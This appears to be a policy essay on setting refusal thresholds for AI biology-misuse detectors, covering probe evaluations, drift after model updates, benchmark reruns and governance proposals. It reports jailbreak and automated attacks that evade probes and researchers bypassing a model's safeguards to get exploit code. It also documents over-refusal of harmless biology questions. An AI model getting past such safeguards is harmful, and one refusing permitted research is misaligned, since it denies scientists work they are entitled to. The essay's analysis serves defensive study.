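Almost all of the roughly 3,200 training prompts were short, and only 41 were attacks that developed over several turns. Ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The researchers chose the thresholds using short prompts and non-coding ordinary traffic. They then tested the probes on ordinary coding prompts, conversations and very long prompts, some of which contained a short attack. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

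The table shows how several designs performed:

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8% | 99% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 3% | 88% | 36% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 14% | 75% | 2% | 5% |
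| Attention probe, switched to maximum scores after training | 1.9% | 44% | 70% | 0% | 3% |
| Probe trained with maximum scores, 20 parts | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 20% | 6% | 14% |

The first two designs missed most of the long attacks because they combine information from every token. A 100-token request is about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the combined weight of hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can still exceed that of a few important ones.

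The designs that over-triggered use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, so every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token of harmless text had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would be flagged 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues also write that the attention probe flags long inputs too often, but in their main results it flagged no ordinary long prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks.

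The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did well on long prompts without training on any. Training an attention probe on long prompts produced similar error rates on them but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Every probe design had difficulty with multi-turn conversations. The two probes that missed the fewest multi-turn attacks flagged at least 70% of harmless security conversations. The selected probe flagged 11% but still missed about a quarter of the attacks. These false positive rates are imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/61, so the researchers apparently tested only 61 harmless conversations, and the selected probe's true rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

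Deliberate attempts to evade the detectors were another unsolved problem. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42% of attacks from automated testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the known jailbreaks and 21% of the automated attacks.

Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, but the poor results for that design may not apply to it, because Anthropic trained its probe differently and Google's linear probes were unusually weak. On a set of unrelated tasks, Google's version typically ranked a positive example above a negative one 81% of the time, compared with 94% for a standard linear method in earlier research. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of their probe with external classifiers doesn't resolve this either, because they cut exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens.

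None of these Gemini tests covers agents. The probes run only on prompts, so they would miss a hazard that first appeared in the model's answer.

### Replacing the model that a probe reads

A probe depends on the protected model's internals, so a new version of the model can change the probe's scores even if users keep asking the same questions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public language models. They trained a probe on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

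The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The two batches differed in the kind of update and in how the models read the prompts, so the results don't show why the first batch did so much worse.

A developer that checked only whether the probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones would have seen almost nothing wrong. Shire and Kim measured ranking with the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. This area changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons.

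In the bell-curve example, if an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, a threshold that used to flag 1% of benign prompts will flag about 15%, even though the order of the prompts stays the same. An update that lowers every score is harder to notice because users see fewer refusals. Suppose a detector's average scores for benign and hazardous prompts are four standard deviations apart, and every score falls by half a standard deviation. The false positive rate drops from 1% to about 0.2%, while the share of hazards missed rises from 5% to 12%.

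Developers can detect most changes in the false positive rate by running stored benign prompts through the new model. Across the layers Shire and Kim tested in the first batch, a check based on the new scores caught 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A check based on ranking caught only 2% of those cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved. Resetting the threshold on stored or fresh benign prompts brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target.

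The developer also needs labelled hazardous prompts, because benign prompts alone can't show whether the probe still catches hazards. Suppose an update brings the average scores of benign and hazardous prompts closer together, from four standard deviations apart to three. A threshold reset to keep flagging 1% of benign prompts would then catch only 75% of hazards instead of 95%.

There is evidence that updates can damage a probe in this second way. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on two small open models before and after up to 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computation, rarely did much damage. Fine-tuning substantially worsened the ranking in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all the updates, the share of harmful prompts caught by probes for harmful requests typically fell by 10 percentage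 points at a 1% false positive rate.

Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there in a different form. Duan recommends checking probes again after every fine-tuning. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update. It found that detectors could fail after their input representations changed by only 1% to 2%, but the researchers created those changes artificially.

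An external classifier avoids the most direct form of this problem because it reads text instead of the protected model's activations. But a new model may answer the same questions differently, so a classifier that judges the answers may flag more or fewer of them.

### From WildChat to live traffic

A detector can refuse a different share of real traffic than of the data used to tune it. Two of the Anthropic classifier systems that Cunningham and colleagues tuned to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

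Both rates were below the target, but by different amounts, so a developer couldn't have predicted both by applying one correction to the WildChat figure. Part of the difference may come from the traffic, because the researchers don't say whether they measured both systems on the same production queries.

A lower flag rate is good for users, but it may mean that the system catches fewer hazards than it could. Suppose a developer is willing to refuse 0.1% of legitimate production traffic, and its detector's average scores for hazardous and legitimate requests are four standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 0.038% of legitimate traffic catches about 74% of hazards, while one that uses the whole allowance catches about 82%.

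### What shadow deployment can measure

Shadow deployment means running a detector on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This tests the detector on real questions in their real proportions, without the risk that a badly chosen threshold will block anyone. If the developer records the scores as well as the decisions, it can calculate how many exchanges other thresholds would have flagged.

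The method can't show how users respond to the new detector's refusals, for example by rewording a question, because nobody receives one. The flag rate also can't show how many hazards the detector misses. If s is the share of hazards caught, f the false positive rate and b the base rate,

flag rate = s × b + f × (1 − b)

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is hazardous and a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate exchanges. In a million exchanges, it would flag about 510 if it catches 95% of hazards and about 500 if it catches none. Random variation typically changes the count by about 22, so the developer can't tell from the count whether the detector catches hazards. A much larger sample would make random variation small relative to the difference, but a small change in the number of people asking about biology could still produce the same difference.

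Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges is an inefficient way to find hazards the detector missed. If it missed 5% of hazards, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged exchanges to find one. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated robustness by paying people to attack the system.

### The same prompts, weeks apart

Outsiders can't run a shadow deployment, but they can send the same questions again. Marshall and colleagues repeated their BioTIER benchmark on four models on 2 July 2026, with identical prompts and grading. The share of prompts that the models correctly refused changed as follows:

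| Model | First run | Correct refusals, first run | Correct refusals, 2 July | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | about 0 |

The three large changes are too big to be random variation between answers, since the researchers sent each of the 398 prompts ten times in each run. The changes were also spread across many subjects. In May, GPT-5.5 refused far more of these prompts than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by July the order had reversed. Comparing models tested on different days can therefore be misleading.

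The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. This is encouraging for Gemini, because a stricter safeguard could easily have blocked more harmless questions. The result is less informative for GPT-5.5, which already answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts in May, so its share could hardly have risen even if OpenAI had loosened a safeguard.

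Marshall and colleagues' software records why each response ended, so they could distinguish blocks by the provider's system from refusals that the model wrote itself. None of Gemini's refusals were system-level blocks in May, but almost all of them were in July.

This pattern points to a new or stricter filter, as SecureBio later concluded. A change only in how Google's system labels refusals wouldn't explain why the total rose by 28 points. The records don't show whether Google changed a threshold, retrained a detector or added a new one, or whether the model itself would have refused the prompts that the system blocked.

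SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly. Between early October and early November 2026, the share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 failed to refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%. The share of harmless prompts it answered rose slightly, staying between 97% and 99%, a small gain for such a large increase in missed refusals. SecureBio traced the change to fewer system-level blocks. A higher threshold would produce this pattern, but so would other changes to the filter.

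Most of the other models that SecureBio tracked were stable over that month. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception because its harmless answers changed, although its correct refusals did not.

### Users' reports of erratic blocking

Users sometimes notice changes in a model's refusals before anyone measures them. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick wrote on bede.im that Claude's sensitivity to biology fluctuated even within a single model release. They reported that an Opus model refused test prompts about DNA structure and k-mers (short stretches of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses in the same week.

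If the account is accurate, the system made some clear mistakes, because a question about DNA structure is ordinary school biology. The account doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, since people are more likely to write about a strange refusal than about a hundred questions that went through normally.

The account also doesn't show that Anthropic changed its safeguards that week. A detector with a constant threshold can mistakenly score an elementary question higher than an advanced one. If the detector also checks the answer, the same question can pass one day and be flagged the next, because the model may write a different answer each time. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would need the exact prompts, the model version and repeated trials on known dates.

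Some reports of inconsistency could plausibly reflect real changes, since three of the four models in BioTIER's repeat runs changed within about seven weeks. But the only Claude model of the four was stable, so the runs don't confirm this report.

Constantinides and Quick's claim that Opus 5.5 seemed to be a step backwards was better supported. Five weeks later, SecureBio found that the model answered far fewer of BioTIER's harmless prompts than any Claude model in the original tests. The bloggers hadn't measured the model's performance, but they had correctly identified a model that needed testing.

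### Checks after release

To keep a threshold valid after release, a developer needs fresh labelled examples of both legitimate and hazardous requests. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a procedure that uses them to decide whether to accept an update to a detector's probes. The developer labels examples that no part of the detector has trained on and uses them to compare the updated version with the old standard. The developer accepts the update only if any fall in the share of hazards caught and any rise in the share of legitimate requests blocked stay within limits set in advance. If no version passes, the developer labels more examples, up to a fixed number, and then fine-tunes the underlying classifier.

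The labelled examples have to resemble the traffic on which the threshold needs to be accurate. Shire and Kim describe another study in which resetting a threshold using benign prompts worked only when those prompts came from the same population as the prompts used to validate it. A threshold that was reset using general conversation may therefore still be wrong for biologists.

Separate rates for each field can prevent two mistakes. The first is concluding that a detector has become stricter when only the mix of questions has changed. If a detector flags 5% of biology questions and nothing else, and biology grows from 1% to 2% of traffic, the overall flag rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. The second is overlooking scientists who become worse off while the overall rate improves. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly refused 28 of BioTIER's harmless prompts, compared with 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it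 refused two of the six prompts on epidemiology and two of the six on parasitology, while Sonnet 4.6 refused none of either.

Six prompts are too few to estimate the rate of wrong refusals for epidemiologists, but a developer could measure it with a larger sample. A developer could also measure the rate separately for groups of users, such as verified researchers and the general public. These groups ask different questions and may have different thresholds, so a low average rate could hide a high rate in one group.

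Repeat benchmarks use the same prompts each time, so a change in the score points to a change in the system, but they can't detect a change in what users ask. They also become less reliable if developers train on the prompts. Marshall and colleagues keep a separate set of prompts in reserve to help detect such training.

Appeals could provide information that a benchmark lacks, because a user can explain what a blocked request was for. According to an Anthropic help page, users who have turned off automatic switching between models can respond to a flag by editing the message and retrying it on an Opus model, or by sending the same message to a less capable model. Neither option includes human review of the decision. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

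If a developer reviewed appeals of refusals, it could use the confirmed mistakes as new training and test examples. It would still need another way to estimate the false positive rate, because many users would switch models instead of appealing. Appeals also wouldn't reveal misses, since someone who receives a hazardous answer has no reason to complain.

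## Who should decide how much to refuse

AI developers currently make most of the decisions about how much biology their models refuse. Governments, biosecurity organisations and research institutions could take over some of this work, because it consists of five separate decisions:

- Defining hazardous content means writing the rules for what a detector should block.
- Valuing the two errors means judging how many wrong refusals are as bad as one missed hazard.
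- Setting the number means turning that judgement into a threshold for a particular detector.
- Granting exceptions means choosing who may get answers that the general public may not.
- Checking the result means measuring both errors and deciding whether they are acceptable.

These decisions require different kinds of knowledge. A virologist may know which laboratory step is dangerous, but has no special authority to say how much delay to vaccine research is acceptable to prevent an attack. Only the developer can see the scores and the traffic, but that doesn't make it the right body to weigh other people's risks.

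The cost-weighted rule shows how two of the decisions could be separated. A public body could announce that a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong refusals without ever seeing a detector score. The developer would then combine that ratio with its own estimate of the base rate to set the threshold. None of the published procedures works this way. In practice, the five decisions are divided roughly as follows:

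| Decision | Who mostly makes it now | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Defining hazardous content | Developers | Outside experts whom developers consult |
| Valuing the two errors | Developers, usually without publishing a ratio | Nobody formally |
| Setting the number | Developers | The US government, indirectly, in one cybersecurity case |
| Granting exceptions | Developers | The US government, as a partner in Anthropic's programme, and institutions that apply on behalf of their researchers |
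| Checking the result | Developers | Government testers and outside organisations such as SecureBio |

### Developers and their incentives

The best argument for letting developers set the refusal threshold is that the right safeguards differ between models and change quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large AI developers, points out that a safeguard's effectiveness may depend on the model and on how the developer releases it. In its review of biology safeguards, the Forum makes no claim about the ideal combination, because researchers are still learning how well each safeguard resists attack. A law that fixed one combination or one threshold could be out of date within months. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its biology rules and retrained its classifier in several weeks.

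Developers already publish frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could help create biological weapons. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in the company's policy, and kept the same biology safeguards. Marshall and colleagues describe similar arrangements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI classifies GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level but not the critical one, and added safeguards as a precaution.

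The capability thresholds in these frameworks determine when a model needs strong safeguards, but they don't limit how much harmless biology those safeguards may block.

A developer's own interests can also distort its judgement, leading it to refuse too little or too much. In the earlier example, a missed hazard did $1 million of expected harm and a wrong refusal did $10, so a miss was 100,000 times as bad. If the developer bore 1% of the harm from a miss, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and 10% of the harm from a wrong refusal, through lost customers, a miss would be only 10,000 times as bad for the company. If the percentages were reversed, it would be a million times as bad.

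Under the earlier assumptions (average scores four standard deviations apart and one hazard in 100,000 questions), the ratio of 100,000 would justify blocking about 23,000 of every million legitimate questions. The company would block about 5,000 in the first case and 77,000 in the second. BioTIER found both very permissive and very strict models, which is at least consistent with both kinds of pressure.

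SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that companies make these high-stakes decisions largely on their own, and that this produces an uneven mix of corporate discretion, broad restrictions and open releases. Some developers let outside organisations test their models, but the companies often set the tests' scope and don't have to act on the findings.

SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys, and to protect developers from liability if they submit their models for testing and address the risks found. This protection could reduce the pressure on developers to refuse everything for fear of a lawsuit. But a developer could address a risk by blocking much more of the legitimate research, so the size of the effect would depend on whether the tests also counted refusals of legitimate requests.

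The physician Céline Gounder (2026) raises a broader objection in *Anthropic report*, written just after Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the scientists, but she points out that no law required it to, so a less careful company could have let the work continue.

### The US restrictions of June 2026

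Governments have information that companies lack, including intelligence about weapons programmes, and they answer to the public in a way that companies don't. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. They also report growing calls for government review and safety standards to replace the current voluntary consultations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, could lead this work.

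Inglesby's argument supports government checks on models, but it doesn't by itself justify letting officials choose a refusal rate. The US government's most forceful intervention so far shows some of the difficulties of doing so. Cybersecurity concerns prompted it, but it affected everyone who used the models, including biologists.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models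 for everyone. SecureBio says the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls on frontier AI. The directive also fit the problem poorly, because nationality is a poor guide to whether a question is hazardous. It would have let an American attacker keep access while cutting off a foreign vaccine researcher. In effect, the government set the refusal rate for foreign nationals at 100%, and because Anthropic could not identify them, that rate applied to everyone.

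On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was still restricted, although it was the version with more safeguards. Officials evidently trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted a detector to screen requests from the general public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

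During those weeks, the government also influenced how the detector worked. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

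Anthropic also argues that the original problem was minor. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it made the right kind of comparison, because a bypass is dangerous to the extent that it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

SecureBio and Anthropic both criticise how the government made its decision. SecureBio says officials improvised and conveyed their concerns informally. It worries that they would do the same after an unexpected jump in a model's biological abilities, where the danger is harder to measure. The Commerce Department keeps the right to reimpose its restrictions. Anthropic wants a durable and transparent process, with rules set in law that apply equally to all frontier developers. It has promised government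 testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

The government's role is less visible in biology. Anthropic describes its access programme for life scientists as a partnership with the US government, but it didn't explain in its August and September announcements whether officials choose the participants, advise on the criteria or only supply information. A rejected scientist would therefore have difficulty knowing who made the decision.

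### What the laws require

Four laws are especially relevant to large AI developers. All four deal with serious risks in general and leave refusal thresholds to the companies.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and covers the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers that sign the code define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

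California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

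Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of these requirements sets a maximum rate for either kind of error, and none makes a developer publish its false positive rate. The duty to report incidents would cover a missed hazard that contributed to an attack, but not a year of wrongly refused vaccine questions. A developer concerned only with its legal exposure would therefore have a reason to lower its threshold for refusing.

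The state laws could still affect thresholds indirectly. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote a limit on wrong refusals into its framework would have to keep to it. The law doesn't require such a limit, though, and an outside auditor checking a developer against its own framework could find full compliance at almost any refusal rate.

Europe is also building the capacity to check models for itself. A consortium that includes SecureBio will spend three years helping the European Commission monitor how AI could widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SecureBio will supply existing biological tests, develop new ones and compare models' performance with that of human experts. Such tests can measure how dangerous a model's unrestricted answers might be, which helps to estimate the harm from answering a request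 that should have been refused. Estimating the harm from wrongly refusing scientists would require different tests that use their legitimate questions.

The US state of Virginia has directed a commission to study a voluntary system in which expert bodies would check models against safety benchmarks. Companies whose models passed would receive a seal of approval. The effect on scientists would depend on which questions the benchmarks included, since a model that refused every biology question could pass a test made up only of hazardous ones.

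### A shared minimum standard

Biosecurity organisations are the obvious candidates to define hazardous content, and to some extent they already do. Marshall and colleagues developed BioTIER's risk categories with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They want developers to agree on a working definition of dangerous biological content and refuse at least the content it covers, though any developer could refuse more.

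Marshall and colleagues mainly argue that lenient models undermine strict ones, because someone refused by one company's model can try another's without any technical skill. If every frontier model refused a category of question, switching between them wouldn't help an attacker. Marshall and colleagues also want to make refusals of harmless questions visible. SecureBio's public tracker shows how often each model answers harmless questions beside how often it refuses hazardous ones, so a company can't look good by refusing everything.

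In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI recommends that companies report their performance on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk. Companies would also report how often their models wrongly refuse harmless prompts. GovAI recommends a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards for different users. It also recommends access programmes that loosen restrictions for vetted researchers and add oversight to compensate.

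It is easier to justify making all developers follow the same reporting standard than making them all meet the same number. The next table applies three possible rules to two developers. The first has a detector whose average scores for hazardous and legitimate questions are three standard deviations apart, and the second has a detector that separates them by five. One in 100,000 questions is hazardous.

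| What the rule fixes | Weaker detector: hazards caught | Weaker detector: legitimate questions blocked per million | Stronger detector: hazards caught | Stronger detector: legitimate questions blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, at 0.1% | 46% | 1,000 | 97% | 1,000 |
| Hazards caught, at 80% | 80% | 15,500 | 80% | 16 |
| Cost ratio, at 1,000 to 1 | 49% | 1,200 | 94% | 310 |

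If the rule sets the level of wrong refusals, the weaker developer may miss more than half of all hazards. If it sets the share of hazards caught, the weaker developer's poor detector gives its users nearly a thousand times as many wrong refusals, and the stronger developer has no reason to catch more than 80% of hazards. Requiring every developer to weigh missed hazards against wrong refusals by the same ratio treats the two errors consistently, but this rule is the hardest of the three to enforce, because an inspector would need to know the base rate and the full range of scores.

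A minimum standard could also be limited to the topics in BioTIER's catastrophe-avoidance tier, with developers setting their own policies for ordinary dual-use research.

Marshall and colleagues themselves warn that uniform rules could leave every developer's safeguards with the same weaknesses. If all developers build their safeguards to pass the same benchmark, an attacker who finds something the benchmark omitted may get past all of them. They recommend testing with varied attacks and revising the categories regularly.

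Models can also share blind spots without a shared standard. In one BioTIER theme, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety, most of the 52 models answered every prompt they should have refused, and even the strictest models answered many of them. A common benchmark revealed this gap and could help developers close it, but a benchmark without that theme would have missed it in every model.

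Uniformity also has a drawback for scientists. When companies' standards differ, a scientist wrongly refused by one company can go to another, as the Nigerian vaccine researcher did. Experts disagree about some labels, as they did over the two requests to design binders for toxins. If a mistaken label became part of a common standard, every company might refuse the same scientist. This is a good reason to keep the standard narrow and give scientists a way to challenge it.

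The organisations proposing these standards have interests too. SecureBio develops biological tests, so it could gain work from a rule that required independent testing. Biosecurity specialists may also give more weight to attacks than to delayed medicines. That is a reason to involve vaccine researchers, clinicians and scientists from countries with fewer institutional resources in deciding how serious each kind of error is.

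Any agreement will probably have to be international. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has launched a working group with Concordia AI, using technical input from SecureBio. The group will bring together experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States who test AI systems' biological capabilities. This is a step towards comparable evidence about what models can do. Agreeing on what they should refuse would be harder, because governments may disagree about how serious the same errors are.

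### Refusing what another model will answer

Some people question whether strict refusal achieves much when capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer the same questions. A developer can't tighten a detector on a model running on someone else's computer, so a strict threshold on a commercial service may inconvenience scientists while attackers use open-weight models instead.

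Marshall and colleagues provide some evidence for this. BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts included only ten that each of the 52 models refused in at least seven out of ten runs. The more permissive models were disproportionately open-weight. The researchers conclude that one company's very high refusal rate matters far less if people can easily obtain a comparably capable model that rarely refuses.

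The argument depends on the permissive models being "comparably capable" to the strict ones. BioTIER doesn't check whether an answer is correct or usable, and a permissive model that gives bad advice on a difficult laboratory problem is a poor substitute for a strict model that could have given good advice. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026.

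If that estimate holds for dangerous biology, refusal by a leading developer delays an attacker's access to its newest capabilities by about four months. This delay is temporary, but it could be valuable if governments and laboratories use it to prepare. It also varies by question. A refusal prevents little harm and still hinders the scientist when open-weight models already explain the material well, but it may prevent nearly all of the harm when only the newest model can help. This supports loosening thresholds for some questions as open-weight models catch up, but not abandoning refusal.

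Individual developers may refuse too little. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and an attacker can use either. If only one refuses, the attacker gets the answer from the other, so each company can correctly say that refusing alone would lose it customers without preventing any harm. If both refused, they would prevent the harm, but neither has a reason to go first. A common minimum standard would solve this problem for the companies that follow it, which is the best reason to take part of the decision away from individual developers.

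Such a standard would have less effect on models that people have already downloaded. For future open-weight releases, the decision would have to be made before publication, either by keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data or by not releasing the weights. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing their most dangerous category of content from training data.

### What research oversight can teach

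Governments and research institutions have shared decisions about dangerous research for decades. In the United States, two federal departments keep a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. Laboratories must register before they can hold one, and the government checks the background of everyone who will have access. Federal inspectors also visit to check compliance. Each laboratory appoints an official responsible for following the rules and manages its own staff and work.

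A separate federal policy covers dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. Under the version published in 2024, scientists assessed whether their own project fell within the policy. A committee at their institution then reviewed that assessment and weighed the risks against the benefits. The federal agency funding the work also had to approve a plan for reducing the risks. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the policy. In September 2026, Gounder still described gaps in the federal rules for risky research.

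Institutions can go beyond the national rules. The Van Andel Institute, an American research institute, aims to host no dual use research of concern at all (*Dual Use Research of Concern*, 2025). It has also set out how it will handle purely computational work, which the federal policy didn't regulate, though the government encouraged institutions to oversee it. Under a common minimum for AI models, public rules would similarly set the lowest acceptable level of caution, and each developer could choose to be stricter.

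*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for using these institutions to control access to AI. Its proposal borrows from money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. An institution would vouch for a researcher and accept responsibility for them. The system would then check for misuse by screening the model's answers and monitoring behaviour over time. The paper argues that this would avoid a new layer of bureaucracy because institutions already vet researchers when they hire and train them, and review their projects for safety and ethics.

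This is a sensible way to divide decisions about exceptions, because a local biosafety committee can ask a virologist what a project is for, who will do it and whether the laboratory is suitable. A detector can't determine any of this from one question. But the comparison between a committee and a refusal threshold fails in several ways.

The most obvious problem with having a committee decide each case is the number of questions. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the detector flags about 10,000 of a million questions. If a committee spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. People can review the rules, a sample of decisions and applications for access, but a detector has to handle the individual questions.

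Research oversight also controls physical materials. A laboratory can lock up a virus and count the vials, and a scientist who is denied the virus may have no other legal way to get it. By contrast, users can copy a model's answer immediately, and can try another model if the first refuses. Developers also can't turn the select agent list directly into a list of forbidden questions, because a rule based on organism names would flag a Lassa vaccine project and miss a hazardous request that named no organism. BioTIER includes prompts that name no organism, so that a model can't do well just by recognising names. It also tags prompts about select agents, so that developers can set separate rules for them. Marshall and colleagues suggest keeping restrictions on those agents even for verified researchers.

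Institutions also differ in how much oversight they can provide, and Marshall and colleagues list this among the obstacles to verified access. If approval by a biosafety committee became the only way past a strict public threshold, small laboratories without a committee would lose access regardless of how dangerous their work was. Publicly funded regional committees could help, but somebody would have to create them and decide whose approval developers should accept.

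Institutional approval is least reliable when the institution itself is the threat, as it was in the Soviet programme Biopreparat. A government with relevant intelligence may know more about such an institution than the developer or a local committee does. This is a stronger reason to give the government a role in granting exceptions than to let it help choose the threshold for everyone else.
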